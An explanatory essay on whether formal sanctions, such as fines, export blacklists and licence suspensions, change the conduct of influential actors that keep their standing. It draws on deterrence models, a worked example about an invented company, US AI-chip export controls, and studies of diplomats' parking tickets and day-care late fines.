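# Whether formal sanctions change the conduct of influential actors who keep their standing

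## What a formal sanction is, and what it means for standing to survive it

A formal sanction is a penalty or restriction that a public authority imposes under stated rules. Governments sanction companies, officials, armed groups and other states, and the targets often keep their wealth, office or official backing afterwards. To learn whether sanctions change what such actors do, economists study fines and sanctioned firms, political scientists study measures against states and their elites, and lawyers study enforcement records. The question also has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because the United States uses export restrictions to limit who can obtain the chips used to train and run AI systems, and some of the buyers and sellers have government backing.

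A formal sanction has a legal basis, unlike a boycott, public criticism or private pressure. The US *Administrative Procedure Act* defines sanctions broadly, to include fines, the seizure or withholding of property, the suspension of a licence and even the requirement to hold one. The Act also limits agencies to sanctions within their delegated jurisdiction and "as authorized by law". International sanctions have a legal basis too. The sanctions scholar Thomas Biersteker explains in a United Nations interview that the Security Council acts under Article 41 of the UN Charter, and that its measures bind every member state once adopted.

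Sanctions differ in what they take away. A fine takes money but leaves the target free to carry on with everything else, and how severe it is depends on how much the target earns.

An export blacklist restricts a named organisation's access to inputs by requiring suppliers to stop selling it certain goods or to ask permission first. The legal duty rests on the suppliers, so the measure affects the target only as far as they comply. China uses such lists, as does the United States. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce barred exports of dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) to 16 US entities in April 2025 and extended a suspension of that ban in November 2026.

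Travel bans take away the target's access to a territory, and asset freezes take away access to the target's own property. The owner of a frozen account still owns the money but cannot spend it. Both are typical targeted sanctions, which United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) contrasts with comprehensive sanctions on a whole country and its population.

Refusing or withdrawing a licence makes the activity itself unlawful for an actor. This is in principle the most direct of the four sanctions, but its effect depends on whether the authority is willing to close a business that other people rely on.

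### Standing and shielding

Standing is the political or economic position that lets an actor keep operating and influencing others. It has several sources, and an actor may have one without the rest. Public office gives a person power over decisions, and sometimes legal immunity. Market position makes customers, and often the state, dependent on a supplier they cannot easily replace. State ownership gives a company a shareholder that also writes laws and can give it more money. Access to officials, which can be extensive even for a wholly private company, gives an actor early warning of new rules and a chance to be heard before they are final.

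Norvane, an invented company, sells two-thirds of the network equipment in its country and makes a yearly profit of 2 billion dollars. The state holds 30 per cent of the shares, the founder sits in parliament, and the chief executive meets the trade minister every month. A regulator discovers that Norvane sold equipment to a prohibited buyer and fines it 40 million dollars, about a week's profit. Norvane pays on time. The founder stays in parliament, customers still have no other supplier of that size, the state keeps its shares, and the next meeting with the minister goes ahead.

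The regulator enforced the law and collected the whole fine, and Norvane's standing is unchanged. These facts don't show whether Norvane will change its conduct. It may end the sales because it fears a larger penalty next time, or it may continue them and treat the 40 million dollars as a cost of a profitable line of business.

Shielding is action by a government to spare an actor from a sanction or to make good its losses, through subsidies, contracts, loans, exemptions or delay. Nobody shielded Norvane in this story, but the trade ministry would have done so if it had padded the company's next contract by 40 million dollars. The category of "relief" in the Administrative Procedure Act includes grants of money, assistance, licences and exemptions, and most relief has nothing to do with sanctions. Relief becomes shielding when it offsets a sanction, which can be hard to establish from outside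 because a ministry may have other reasons for awarding a contract.

Delay is the least visible form. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, published a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain blacklisted companies. That November it suspended the rule for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no substantive reason for the second postponement. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), connects it with a trade truce under which Beijing suspended its own restrictions on rare earth exports. On that reading, the affiliates' reprieve came from a deal between two governments. The rule has stayed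 on the books since November 2025 but has not applied to anyone.

A target's home government can also shield it by keeping foreign inspectors out. BIS carries out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Under BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, a company can be blacklisted because its host government persistently fails to cooperate with these checks, even if the company has no control over that.

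### Cost, capacity and conduct

A sanction can cause its target to lose money, share value, contracts or time. It can also change the target's capacity, meaning what it can still do, and its conduct, meaning what it actually does. Each of these can change without the others, and much confusion about whether sanctions "work" comes from measuring one and drawing a conclusion about another.

Suppose foreign governments now forbid their suppliers to sell advanced chips to Norvane. If Norvane finds a reseller who charges double, its costs rise but its capacity doesn't change. If it finds no reseller, it can no longer build its best equipment, but it may go on selling older models to the same prohibited buyer. Its capacity then falls while the offending conduct continues. Or Norvane might drop the buyer at the first rumour of a ban, changing its conduct at almost no cost.

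A study of Norvane's share price would measure cost, and a study of the quality of its equipment would measure capacity, but neither would count the sales to the prohibited buyer, which are what the regulator objected to. Researchers can end up with the wrong measure because listed companies' accounts and share prices are public, whereas targets usually try to hide prohibited conduct. Even a direct count of Norvane's sales can mislead. If Norvane stops selling and a sister company takes over the orders, Norvane's records will show perfect compliance, but the buyer will have the same equipment as before.

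The distinction matters for judging success because governments want different things from sanctions. United Nations University lists three purposes: coercing targets into changing their behaviour, constraining them from prohibited activities, and signalling that someone has violated an international norm. *Hard Targets* (Herbert and Bird, 2023), a framework for sanctions against organised crime, also separates coercion from constraint. It defines coercing an actor as influencing it to change its conduct in full or in part, and constraining an actor as impeding its ability to act.

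Coercion and deterrence work through the target's own choice. The target could carry on but decides not to, in the simplest account because the gain is smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Disabling an actor doesn't depend on its choice, since a developer without chips cannot train a large model even if it wants to. A sanction meant as a signal is aimed at allies, voters, or other companies that might be tempted to do the same thing, rather than at the target.

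A sanction meant to disable a target can therefore succeed even if the target remains defiant. If the sanction was meant to deter, it can fail even after costing the target a fortune. These purposes partly overlap. *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions* defines constraint to include raising a target's costs and forcing it to change strategy, which is already a change in conduct. But a target may change strategy by finding another way to the same end, which a researcher who records only that "behaviour changed" will miss.

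### What the target would have done anyway

Showing that a sanction changed conduct requires comparing what the target did with what it would have done without the sanction, which nobody can observe. Norvane's sales to the prohibited buyer, for example, might have stopped because the buyer ran out of money. Researchers usually estimate what the target would have done from the conduct of similar actors who were not sanctioned.

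The most common way of using such a group is difference-in-differences. Suppose that sanctioned companies made 100 prohibited shipments a month before the sanction and 70 after it, while comparable companies that escaped the sanction went from 80 to 60. Shipments by the sanctioned group fell by 30, but the other group's fell by 20 with no sanction at all. Subtracting one change from the other gives the estimate:

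(70 − 100) − (60 − 80) = −10

By this calculation, the sanction prevented 10 shipments a month. The two groups need not start from the same level, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the sanction, average shipments in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, set out this reasoning formally, using US states that did or did not expand Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. They make explicit that the resulting figure is an average effect on those who received the treatment. A figure for sanctioned companies need not hold for companies that have never been sanctioned.

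Shielding makes the effect of a sanction harder to measure. If a government lends money to the sanctioned companies in the same month, the calculation gives the combined effect of the sanction and the loan. A small combined effect could mean that the sanction was weak, or that it was strong but the loan offset most of it. Unsanctioned companies can also become a poor comparison group. If they pick up the orders that sanctioned companies lose, their shipments rise because of the sanction and no longer show what would have happened without it.

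Timing also matters because people act on what they expect. Piccininni and colleagues observe that the "no anticipation" assumption in this literature, taken literally, means only that the future cannot affect the past. Researchers worry about behaviour that changes once a plan becomes known. A company that expects to be blacklisted may hoard chips beforehand, which inflates the "before" figure for purchases and exaggerates the later fall. If a company instead stops offending as soon as it hears the threat, the improvement is already in the "before" figure and is not attributed to the sanction. A study therefore has to specify whether it estimates the effect of announcing a sanction or the effect of applying it.

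Researchers often test the comparison by checking whether the two groups were already diverging before the sanction. This check has limits because, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out, an early divergence may reflect anticipation of the sanction, a failure of parallel trends, or both.

Threats also create a selection problem that affects the whole literature on sanctions. Drezner (2003) sets out the game-theoretic argument in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*. A target that would rather concede than be sanctioned has an incentive to concede while the sanction is still a threat. Most successes should therefore come before any sanction is imposed, and the sanctions that are imposed will fall disproportionately on targets that did not give in to the threat.

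Suppose a regulator threatens to sanction 100 companies. Seventy stop the offending conduct, 30 carry on and are sanctioned, and 3 of those 30 then stop. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 10 per cent, although 73 companies changed course after the threat. (Some of the 73 might have stopped anyway, so that figure does not measure the policy's effect either.) Nooruddin (2002) calls this problem "strategic censoring" and proposes a statistical model that jointly estimates the chance that a government imposes a sanction and the chance that the sanction succeeds.

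Selection bias can also come from how governments choose influential targets. Officials may leave the best-connected companies alone, which keeps them out of the data, or they may sanction a prominent target mainly for the symbolism. The direction of the bias is hard to know in advance. A study that looks only at actors who kept their standing has also chosen its cases partly by their outcome, because a sanction can cause a loss of office or market share. A sounder design records each actor's standing before the sanction and then follows all of them, including those who lose it.

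### The machinery of US export controls

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating it: large training runs need conspicuous amounts of equipment and electricity, governments can restrict access to chips, and operations can be counted. Compute controls are legal limits on who may buy, receive or rent compute.

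In the United States, exporters need a licence from BIS to send chips above certain performance thresholds to certain countries. Separate requirements apply to organisations on the Entity List, the BIS blacklist. BIS explains that a committee from several departments, chaired by Commerce, generally decides which organisations to add or remove. An organisation can be listed if there is reasonable cause to believe that it has acted, or may well act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. A listed organisation can ask for removal, and BIS may agree if the activity that led to the listing has ended and is unlikely to resume. BIS cannot list US persons, including American chip suppliers and AI developers.

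A supplier may still apply for a licence after a listing, so listing is not quite a ban. But BIS says the review policy is "most commonly, a presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. Other rules, including BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), provide for case-by-case review.

Diversion is the movement of controlled goods to a user or country not authorised to have them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how chips pass from designers and server builders through a few large distributors to a scattered network of small resellers. The original seller is liable for what a reseller does only if the seller had "knowledge" of the intended diversion, though it is not allowed to ignore warning signs. Refusing a target a licence limits its capacity only as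 long as chips licensed to others do not reach it.

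## Theory: when a penalty should deter an actor who keeps its position

The economics of deterrence treats breaking a rule as a choice like any other. Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a person commits an offence when he expects to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources another way. He meant this to cover every kind of violation, from murder to tax evasion, so it also applies to a company deciding whether to make a prohibited sale.

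In its simplest form the model compares two sums of money. If G is the gain from the offence, p the probability of punishment and F the penalty, the actor complies when

G < p × F

This version assumes a risk-neutral actor, meaning one that cares only about the average result. Becker's own version allows for attitudes to risk by using expected utility:

p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the offender's income from the offence, including any psychological reward, and U is how useful that income is to him. A 10 per cent rise in the probability of punishment deters a risk-neutral offender exactly as much as a 10 per cent rise in the penalty. An offender who likes risk responds more to the probability, and one who dislikes risk responds more to the penalty.

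Becker cites early estimates that, for seven serious crimes in the United States, offending fell when punishment was more likely or more severe, and that likelihood usually had the larger effect. These estimates cover ordinary criminals, who could rarely expect help from a government ministry.

### Adding standing and shielding to the model

Becker's p is the probability of conviction, and in his model punishment follows conviction. For an actor with standing these events can come apart. A regulator may discover an offence and do nothing about it, or impose a fine that the government quietly repays. Three additional terms capture this, with p now meaning only the probability of detection:

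- s is the probability that the authority, having detected the offence, applies the penalty and keeps it in force.
- c is the share of F that the state repays.
- L is the loss of standing that comes with the penalty, expressed in money.

The actor then complies when

G < p × s × [(1 − c)F + L]

Take Norvane, the invented equipment maker with a yearly profit of $2 billion, and suppose that the fine for selling to the prohibited buyer is now $300 million instead of $40 million. All the figures are illustrative. The sales bring in $100 million, the regulator has a one in five chance of discovering them, and a fine survives lobbying and appeals half the time. The trade ministry repays half of any fine through padded contracts, and Norvane's standing is not at risk. The expected penalty is

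0.2 × 0.5 × [(1 − 0.5) × $300m + 0] = $15m

Norvane makes the sales. It would also have made them under Becker's original formula, because a one in five chance of losing $300 million is an expected loss of $60 million. Under that formula, though, a fine of just over $500 million would have deterred it. With the weaker enforcement and the repayments, a fine alone would have to exceed $2 billion, a full year's profit.

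Even that figure holds only if the ministry repays half of a fine of any size. If it instead covers everything above the first $150 million, the expected penalty stays at $15 million however large the fine becomes.

Now suppose that the regulator can also suspend Norvane's licence for a year, at a cost to the company of about $2 billion. With L at $2 billion and everything else unchanged, the expected penalty rises to

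0.2 × 0.5 × [$150m + $2,000m] = $215m

Norvane complies. The fine contributes only $15 million of this total, and the possible loss of a year's business supplies the rest.

The formula treats Norvane as a single decision-maker, but a company's decisions are made by several people with different interests. A sales director whose bonus depends on the prohibited contract may gain personally while the shareholders bear the fine. For him, G is the bonus and F is any penalty the company or a court would impose on him. A penalty on the company then changes his conduct only if it leads someone inside the company to supervise him more closely.

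If a state repays a company's fines in full, the extended formula predicts that higher fines will not change the company's conduct, but that a threat to its licence or market share will still reduce offending. Evidence against this prediction would be a fully compensated company that cut its violations after fines rose, with no change in enforcement or in the risk to its standing. A fine that increased offending, as can happen when people treat a fine as a price, would also be evidence against it.

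Widespread compliance by companies that could profit from offending would also count against Becker's model. A defender could reply that these companies feel guilt or pride, and could add those feelings to the calculation, because Becker includes psychological rewards. The model can therefore be refuted only if researchers estimate the gain and the expected penalty before they look at what the company did.

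### Penalties too costly to impose

The example so far holds s at one half whether the penalty is a fine or a year's suspension. That is unlikely, because a suspension would hurt many people besides Norvane. The company supplies two-thirds of the country's network equipment, so its customers would face shortages. The state owns 30 per cent of the shares and would lose about $600 million of the $2 billion itself. If officials would follow through in only one case in twenty, the expected penalty becomes

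0.2 × 0.05 × $2,150m = $21.5m

Norvane resumes the sales. With these figures, the company complies only if the chance that officials carry out the full penalty is at least about 23 per cent.

The credibility problem is that an authority may be unwilling to accept the consequences of a penalty large enough to deter an important actor. Before the offence, the regulator wants Norvane to believe it would be suspended. Afterwards, the prohibited equipment has already gone, and a suspension would add to the harm. A regulator that weighs only the consequences of this one case will settle for a fine, and a well-advised company will expect it to.

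Becker expresses the cost of a punishment to society as a multiple, b, of its cost to the offender. For a fine, b is about zero, apart from the expense of collection, because the money the offender loses goes to somebody else. For imprisonment, b is greater than one, because the prisoner loses his earnings and freedom while others pay for guards and buildings. Suspending a dominant supplier resembles imprisonment in this respect, and b tends to be higher the more others depend on the actor.

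If s falls as the penalty rises, a harsher law can deter less than a milder one, which also undermines the original model's apparent case for replacing enforcement with harsher penalties. Catching offenders requires police, judges and inspectors, whereas raising the penalty in the statute costs almost nothing. Becker shows that if offenders are risk-neutral, a government minimises the total loss by lowering the probability of punishment towards zero and raising the penalty to match. He suggests the saving in enforcement costs may explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh sentences with a low chance of conviction. But the saving is real only if the government carries out the sentence when it catches someone.

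An authority can make s less dependent on the circumstances of a single case. A legislature can remove the regulator's discretion by making the penalty automatic, though it can later amend or delay the law. A regulator that oversees many companies also has a reason to accept a large loss once, because every other company will then raise its estimate of s. This reason is weaker if no other company is in the offender's position, for example if Norvane has no rival of comparable size.

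If the credibility argument is right, the actors with the most standing should respond least to the harshest penalties the law allows, and more to moderate penalties that officials routinely apply. If a dominant company stopped offending when a government introduced a drastic penalty, even though officials had never used such a penalty against a company of its importance, that would be evidence against the argument.

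### When a government shields a firm

The extended formula takes c, the share repaid, as given. *The Sword and the Shield* (2017), by the economists Ahn and Ludema, uses a model of a government whose firms come under foreign sanctions to explain where shielding comes from. These sanctions cut firms off from imported inputs, so the model fits an export blacklist better than a fine.

The model has two countries, one imposing sanctions and one whose firms are the targets. Events unfold in four stages:

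1. The foreign government sanctions selected firms, and each of them loses access to some imported inputs.
2. The home government offers every firm a contract to supply it with goods. If a firm refuses, the government can nationalise it, at some cost.
3. Each firm learns how strong private demand for its product is.
4. The firms that remain open produce and sell.

Losing inputs raises a firm's marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. If n is the fraction of inputs still available and ξ measures how easily the firm can replace one input with another, marginal cost rises from 1 to

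n^(1/(1 − ξ))

If a firm keeps 64 per cent of its inputs and ξ is 3, its marginal cost rises by 25 per cent. If inputs are harder to replace, so that ξ is 2, the same loss raises marginal cost by 56 per cent. Higher costs raise prices and reduce sales, and some firms can no longer cover their fixed costs.

Which firms the government shields depends on how much it values their output. Ahn and Ludema call this value γ. It can be high because a firm makes a weapon that the government needs for the policy that provoked the sanctions, or because the firm provides "crony services" of value only to the leader. If γ is high enough, the government would rather bear the cost of nationalising the firm than lose its product, so the threat to nationalise becomes credible.

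If the threat is credible, the firm's owners know that they will get nothing if they refuse the contract, so the government can offer terms that leave them with no profit. It adjusts its payments so that the firm breaks even whether private demand is high or low. This also protects the firm against sanctions, because when sanctions raise its input costs, the government pays more and the owners are no worse off. In this model, shielding is insurance that the owners pay for with the profits they would otherwise have kept.

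Firms below the threshold keep their profits and bear the risk. A sanction reduces their expected profit in proportion to their private sales, and some close. The government loses too, because the goods it buys from them now cost more to make, but it does not absorb the owners' losses.

Shielding therefore moves the cost of a sanction from the firm to the government. Ahn and Ludema conclude that sanctions on firms the government must protect do more damage to the government and less to the firm. Former senior US officials told them that the US had deliberately chosen Russian firms that the Russian government could and would shield. In a later version of the paper, Ahn and Ludema (2019) infer from the performance of sanctioned Russian firms that shielding added substantially to the total cost of the sanctions.

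This result depends on the main model's assumption that the government values a firm only as a source of goods. Ahn and Ludema note that if the government also cared directly about the firm's profits, as a ruler might if his friends owned the firm, a sanction would hurt the government equally whether or not it shielded the firm.

The result also depends on who imposes the penalty. When a foreign authority fines Norvane and the trade ministry repays half, the home government loses $150 million. When Norvane's own government imposes the fine and repays half, the ministry returns money that the treasury has just collected. This leaves the public finances no worse than before the fine, so shielding Norvane from a domestic fine puts little of this pressure on the government.

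In the model, a sanctioned firm produces less because its inputs cost more, and output falls by the same proportion for shielded and unshielded firms. If a 1 per cent price rise cuts demand by 3 per cent, a 25 per cent rise in marginal cost cuts output by almost half. The government's payments make up the lost income but do not replace the missing inputs, so a sanction could reduce what a shielded firm can do even if its accounts show no damage.

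Ahn and Ludema say that they do not address whether sanctions change a regime's behaviour, and their model contains no variable for the offending conduct. The model still implies that a fully shielded firm has no financial reason to change course, so any pressure to do so has to come through its government. The government has reason to change the policy only if shielding and its other losses cost more than the policy is worth to it. If it values the policy at $10 billion and shielding costs $1 billion, it will pay for the shielding and keep the policy.

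The account of shielding would be weakened if governments gave no more help to firms they depended on than to others, or if sanctioned firms with high γ lost as much revenue as other sanctioned firms. But γ can include services to a leader's friends, so a researcher could describe almost any rescued firm as important after the fact. A fair test therefore requires a list of important firms drawn up before the sanctions. The further claim that shielding puts useful pressure on a regime would lose support if governments that spent heavily on shielding were no more willing to make concessions than similar governments that spent little.

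### Escalating penalties

One answer to the credibility problem is to give the regulator more penalties to choose from. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed this in 1992, in a model that *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* describes as arguably the most influential recent model of regulatory enforcement. They arrange sanctions in a pyramid. The regulator begins at the base with persuasion, which it expects to settle most cases. If the company does not respond, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. Temporary suspension of the licence is the step above prosecution, and permanent revocation is at the peak.

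The regulator escalates only when the company refuses to cooperate, and eases off when the company cooperates. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat.

The pyramid is meant to work on companies with different motives. Some managers obey a rule because it is the law, and treating them as cheats from the outset can make them resentful and less cooperative. Others obey only when it is in their interest, and will exploit a regulator that never punishes. Starting gently preserves the goodwill of the first group, while the prospect of harsher penalties gives the second a reason to comply. If a company is determined to offend whatever the penalty, the regulator may have to revoke its licence so that it can no longer operate.

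For an actor with standing, the intermediate steps matter most. A regulator whose only serious power is to close a business will seldom find an offence grave enough to justify using it, and companies know this. Suppose that Norvane's regulator could suspend the licence for three months instead of a year, at a cost to the company of $500 million, and that officials would carry out this smaller penalty in eight cases out of ten. The expected penalty is then

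0.2 × 0.8 × [$150m + $500m] = $104m

That is just enough to make Norvane comply, whereas a year's suspension with a one in twenty chance of enforcement had an expected cost of only $21.5 million. The smaller penalty deters more because Norvane believes it will be enforced.

Escalation can also discourage delay. When a regulator negotiates over every violation, a company can save money by holding out, even if complying would cost less than the eventual fine, because delay postpones the expense and may win concessions. If each refusal brings a heavier penalty and more frequent inspections, holding out becomes more expensive over time.

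The upper levels of the pyramid are supposed to influence conduct even when regulators rarely use them. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, calls such regulators "Benign Big Guns" because they can speak softly while holding severe sanctions and a range of lesser ones. This is hard to reconcile with an actor that the state cannot do without. If Norvane is sure that it will never lose its licence for good, the most it has to fear is the harshest penalty officials would actually impose. It can refuse every request up to that point and treat the penalties as an expense. The lower sanctions may still deter it, but only through the harm they do themselves, not through the threat of permanently losing its licence.

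The model also applies only when the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly. An inspector will return to a nursing home or a mine, so its cooperation today affects how the inspector treats it next year. A trading company set up for a single prohibited deal has no future dealings with the regulator to protect, and would take advantage of one that began with persuasion.

A different objection concerns the severe sanction at the peak. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research by Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues, who found that nonviolent movements against governments were twice as likely to succeed as armed ones, and that a violent wing made nonviolent movements less effective. The paper takes these findings to refute the "benign big gun" as a general theory of social action. The findings show that an extreme threat can be counterproductive,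 but they provide little evidence about the regulation of companies, because an armed uprising is so different from the withdrawal of a licence under stated rules.

Ayres and Braithwaite's model predicts better compliance where regulators have a graded set of sanctions they are able and willing to use than where they have only small fines or only the power to close a business. It also predicts that regulators will rarely need the most severe sanctions. Rare use is weak evidence for the model, however, because an agency that is afraid of its industry would also rarely use them. The Australian agencies that Ayres and Braithwaite cite, which had the power to shut businesses down but hardly ever used it, fit either explanation. Only the rate of violations can distinguish the two. The model would be wrong if companies facing credible graded sanctions broke the rules as often as comparable companies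 that did not face them, or if escalation regularly led companies to resist more.

### Why a threat can work better than its use

Threatening a sanction can be more effective than using one. The simplest reason is that when the threat deters the actor, the authority avoids the burden of imposing the penalty.

A threat aimed at a known offender has a further advantage over a general rule. Once the regulator has discovered Norvane's sales and ordered the company to stop, the chance of detection no longer reduces the expected penalty. Suppose that continuing the sales would bring in another $100 million. Even the year's suspension, with its one in twenty chance of enforcement, now has an expected cost of

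0.05 × $2,150m = $107.5m

which is more than Norvane would gain. The calculation assumes that the regulator can tell whether the sales have stopped. If Norvane can pass the orders to a sister company without anyone noticing, the chance of detection falls again and much of the threat's force goes with it.

The theory of threats works backwards from the authority's final choice of whether to impose the sanction on a target that has refused to comply. One stage earlier, the target predicts that choice and compares the harm it would suffer from the sanction with what it would lose by conceding. Drezner's argument that most successes come at the threat stage rests on this reasoning.

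If both sides knew everything about each other, a sanction meant only to extract a concession would never be imposed. The target would either give in to the threat or be so determined that imposing the sanction was pointless. Real sanctions therefore suggest that one side misjudged the other, or that the authority had another purpose, such as disabling the target or maintaining its own reputation for carrying out threats. Misjudgement is likely with a well-connected target, which may count on friends in government to block the sanction. Once the sanction is imposed, the target corrects its estimate of s and may concede.

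Imposing a sanction can also weaken later deterrence. A company that has permanently lost its licence or its foreign suppliers cannot lose them again, so L is smaller the next time it considers an offence. An authority can keep some influence by offering to lift the sanction in return for better conduct, but the target has to believe that offer as well as the original threat.

*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) presents a model in which both sides weigh the conflicts they expect in future as well as the immediate costs. A government that expects to face the same opponent again may refuse to concede even when conceding would be less costly today, because a concession could weaken its position next time. A government may reason the same way about a company it backs. If Norvane's government would pay it $150 million to avoid appearing to surrender, continuing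 is worth $250 million to the company, and an expected penalty of $215 million no longer deters it.

A government can weaken the threat of foreign sanctions by promising in advance to cover any losses they cause its firms. The firms then have less reason to give in, and the foreign authority may decide that the sanction is not worth imposing. In that case the promise has protected the firms at no cost to the government, which has to pay only if the sanction is imposed and causes losses.

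If the theory is correct, targets should change their conduct mainly after a sanction is threatened and before it is imposed. Those with much to lose and good reason to believe the threat should change most. The theory would fail if these targets changed course no more often than similar actors whom nobody had threatened. It would also be in doubt if most of these targets understood and believed the threat but conceded only once the sanction was in force.

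## Experiments and natural experiments on people with immunity or connections

To test the theory, researchers need cases in which the penalty changes while the actor's standing stays the same. Sanctions on large companies seldom provide such cases, because the government imposing the penalty often has other disputes with the company or its home state. Economists have found better cases among diplomats, mayors and executives. Where they could not run an experiment, they used natural experiments, which are rule changes or lotteries that others had arranged for other reasons.

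### Diplomats' parking in New York

Diplomats posted to the United Nations, and their families, have immunity from prosecution and lawsuits in the United States. Until late 2002, New York police could ticket a diplomat's car, but the city could do nothing if the diplomat ignored the ticket. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million.

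In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York City to remove the diplomatic licence plates from any vehicle with three or more unpaid tickets, and the city quickly did so to vehicles from 30 countries as a warning to others. Another new measure let the city ask for 110 per cent of a country's unpaid fines to be deducted from its US aid, but nobody ever used it.

In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) counted the unpaid parking tickets of 149 countries' missions, which had about 1,700 diplomats at the start, from November 1997 to November 2005. The average country collected 978 unpaid tickets in the five years before enforcement changed in November 2002 and 11 in the three years after. The yearly average fell by 98 per cent, from about 196 to fewer than 4.

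Countries differed enormously before the change and much less afterwards, as these figures for unpaid tickets per diplomat per year show:

| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 249.4 | 0.15 |
| Egypt | 141.4 | 0.33 |
| Bulgaria | 119.0 | 1.64 |
| Nigeria | 59.4 | 0.44 |
| Benin | 50.4 | 6.50 |
| Italy | 14.8 | 0.80 |
| France | 6.2 | 0.14 |
| Norway | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The expected-penalty formula implies that every diplomat facing no penalty would park illegally whenever it was convenient, but the "before" column shows that the Norwegians did not. Fisman and Miguel compared the tickets with an index of corruption in each diplomat's home country, based largely on surveys of experts and investors. Moving from Nigeria's score to Norway's was associated with about 80 per cent fewer violations. They conclude that diplomats brought their home country's norms with them. However, enforcement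 had a larger effect, and it cut violations by about the same proportion whether or not the home country was corrupt.

Norms also weakened when nobody enforced the rules. Diplomats committed more parking violations the longer they stayed in New York, and the proportional increase was steepest among those from less corrupt countries. In that group, almost all of the increase came before the crackdown. Fisman and Miguel suggest that newcomers gradually learned what immunity allowed them to do.

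Unpaid tickets fell mostly because diplomats changed where they parked, not because they started paying. Fisman and Miguel's estimate implies that the yearly total of paid and unpaid tickets fell by about 94 per cent. Before the change in enforcement, diplomats paid about 8 per cent of their tickets.

The study has no comparison group of drivers whom the new rule did not affect. This would matter more if violations had fallen less or more slowly. Violations did drop once without any new penalty, by roughly 80 per cent after the attacks of September 2001, as Fisman and Miguel reported in *Cultures of Corruption* (2006), an earlier version of the study. But that drop was temporary, and it falls within the "before" period, so it makes the later decline look smaller.

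The study also avoids the selection problem that affects records of imposed sanctions, because it counts tickets for all the missions, including those whose diplomats changed their habits before any of their plates were taken away.

### Why losing the plates mattered more than the fines

The diplomats lost very little, since the new rule did not affect their rank, their posts or their immunity from prosecution, which rests on a 1961 international convention. Their home governments do not seem to have punished them either. Fisman and Miguel found no sign that diplomats who got parking tickets early in a posting left New York sooner than others. A former city commissioner told them that in the 1980s missions rarely, if ever, disciplined staff over parking.

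In the extended formula, immunity had set s, the chance that a detected offence leads to a penalty, at zero, so a fine ten times as large would have had no more effect. Taking the plates needed no court case and no cooperation from the diplomat or the home government, because American officials controlled the plates. A foreign ministry could repay a diplomat's fine, but it had no way to issue a New York licence plate. Taking the plates also did little harm to the city, since nobody else depended on a diplomat being able to park. After the first 30 countries lost plates, the other missions could see that the city was willing to do it.

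This explanation fits the evidence, but so do others. The threat to foreign aid arrived at the same time and may have led some governments to discipline their staff. Comparing the fall in violations between countries that did and did not receive US aid would help to test this, but Fisman and Miguel report only that recipients of economic aid had fewer violations over the whole period. *Cultures of Corruption* also describes the city's new powers differently, as towing cars and revoking parking permits, so it is unclear which lost privilege mattered most. A car without diplomatic plates also can no longer collect diplomatic tickets, so some of the fall may have occurred because the worst offenders lost their plates rather than because they chose to obey.

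The result should carry over best to other offences that are easy to see and bring only a small gain. Norvane's prohibited sales are neither. Suppose its regulator can withdraw a fast-track export permit for a year, which would cost Norvane $300 million, and that officials would do so in nine cases out of ten. If a prohibited sale were as visible as a badly parked car, with a 90 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty would be

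0.9 × 0.9 × $300m = $243m

and Norvane would give up its $100 million gain. With the one in five chance of detection assumed earlier, it is only

0.2 × 0.9 × $300m = $54m

and Norvane makes the sales. The trade ministry could also compensate Norvane for the slower permits, which would reduce the figure further.

### A fine that increased the offence

New York replaced an empty penalty with a credible one, but introducing a small, certain penalty can have the opposite effect. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. For the first four weeks they only recorded late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for parents who came ten or more minutes late. The other four had no fine. At the start of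 week 17 the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

The average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the figures for individual centres, was:

| | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres with no fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The difference-in-differences estimate for the period of the fine is

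(16.4 − 8.0) − (9.2 − 10.0) = 9.2

so the fine caused about nine extra late arrivals a week at each centre. Withdrawing it did not bring the old level back.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that their data cannot rule out either. The first is that parents' contracts did not mention lateness, so a parent who was late too often might have feared something serious, such as the centre excluding the child. Parents inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and they had no reason to start worrying again when the centre withdrew it. The second is that parents had felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness. Once staying late had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked, and they still felt that way after the fine ended.

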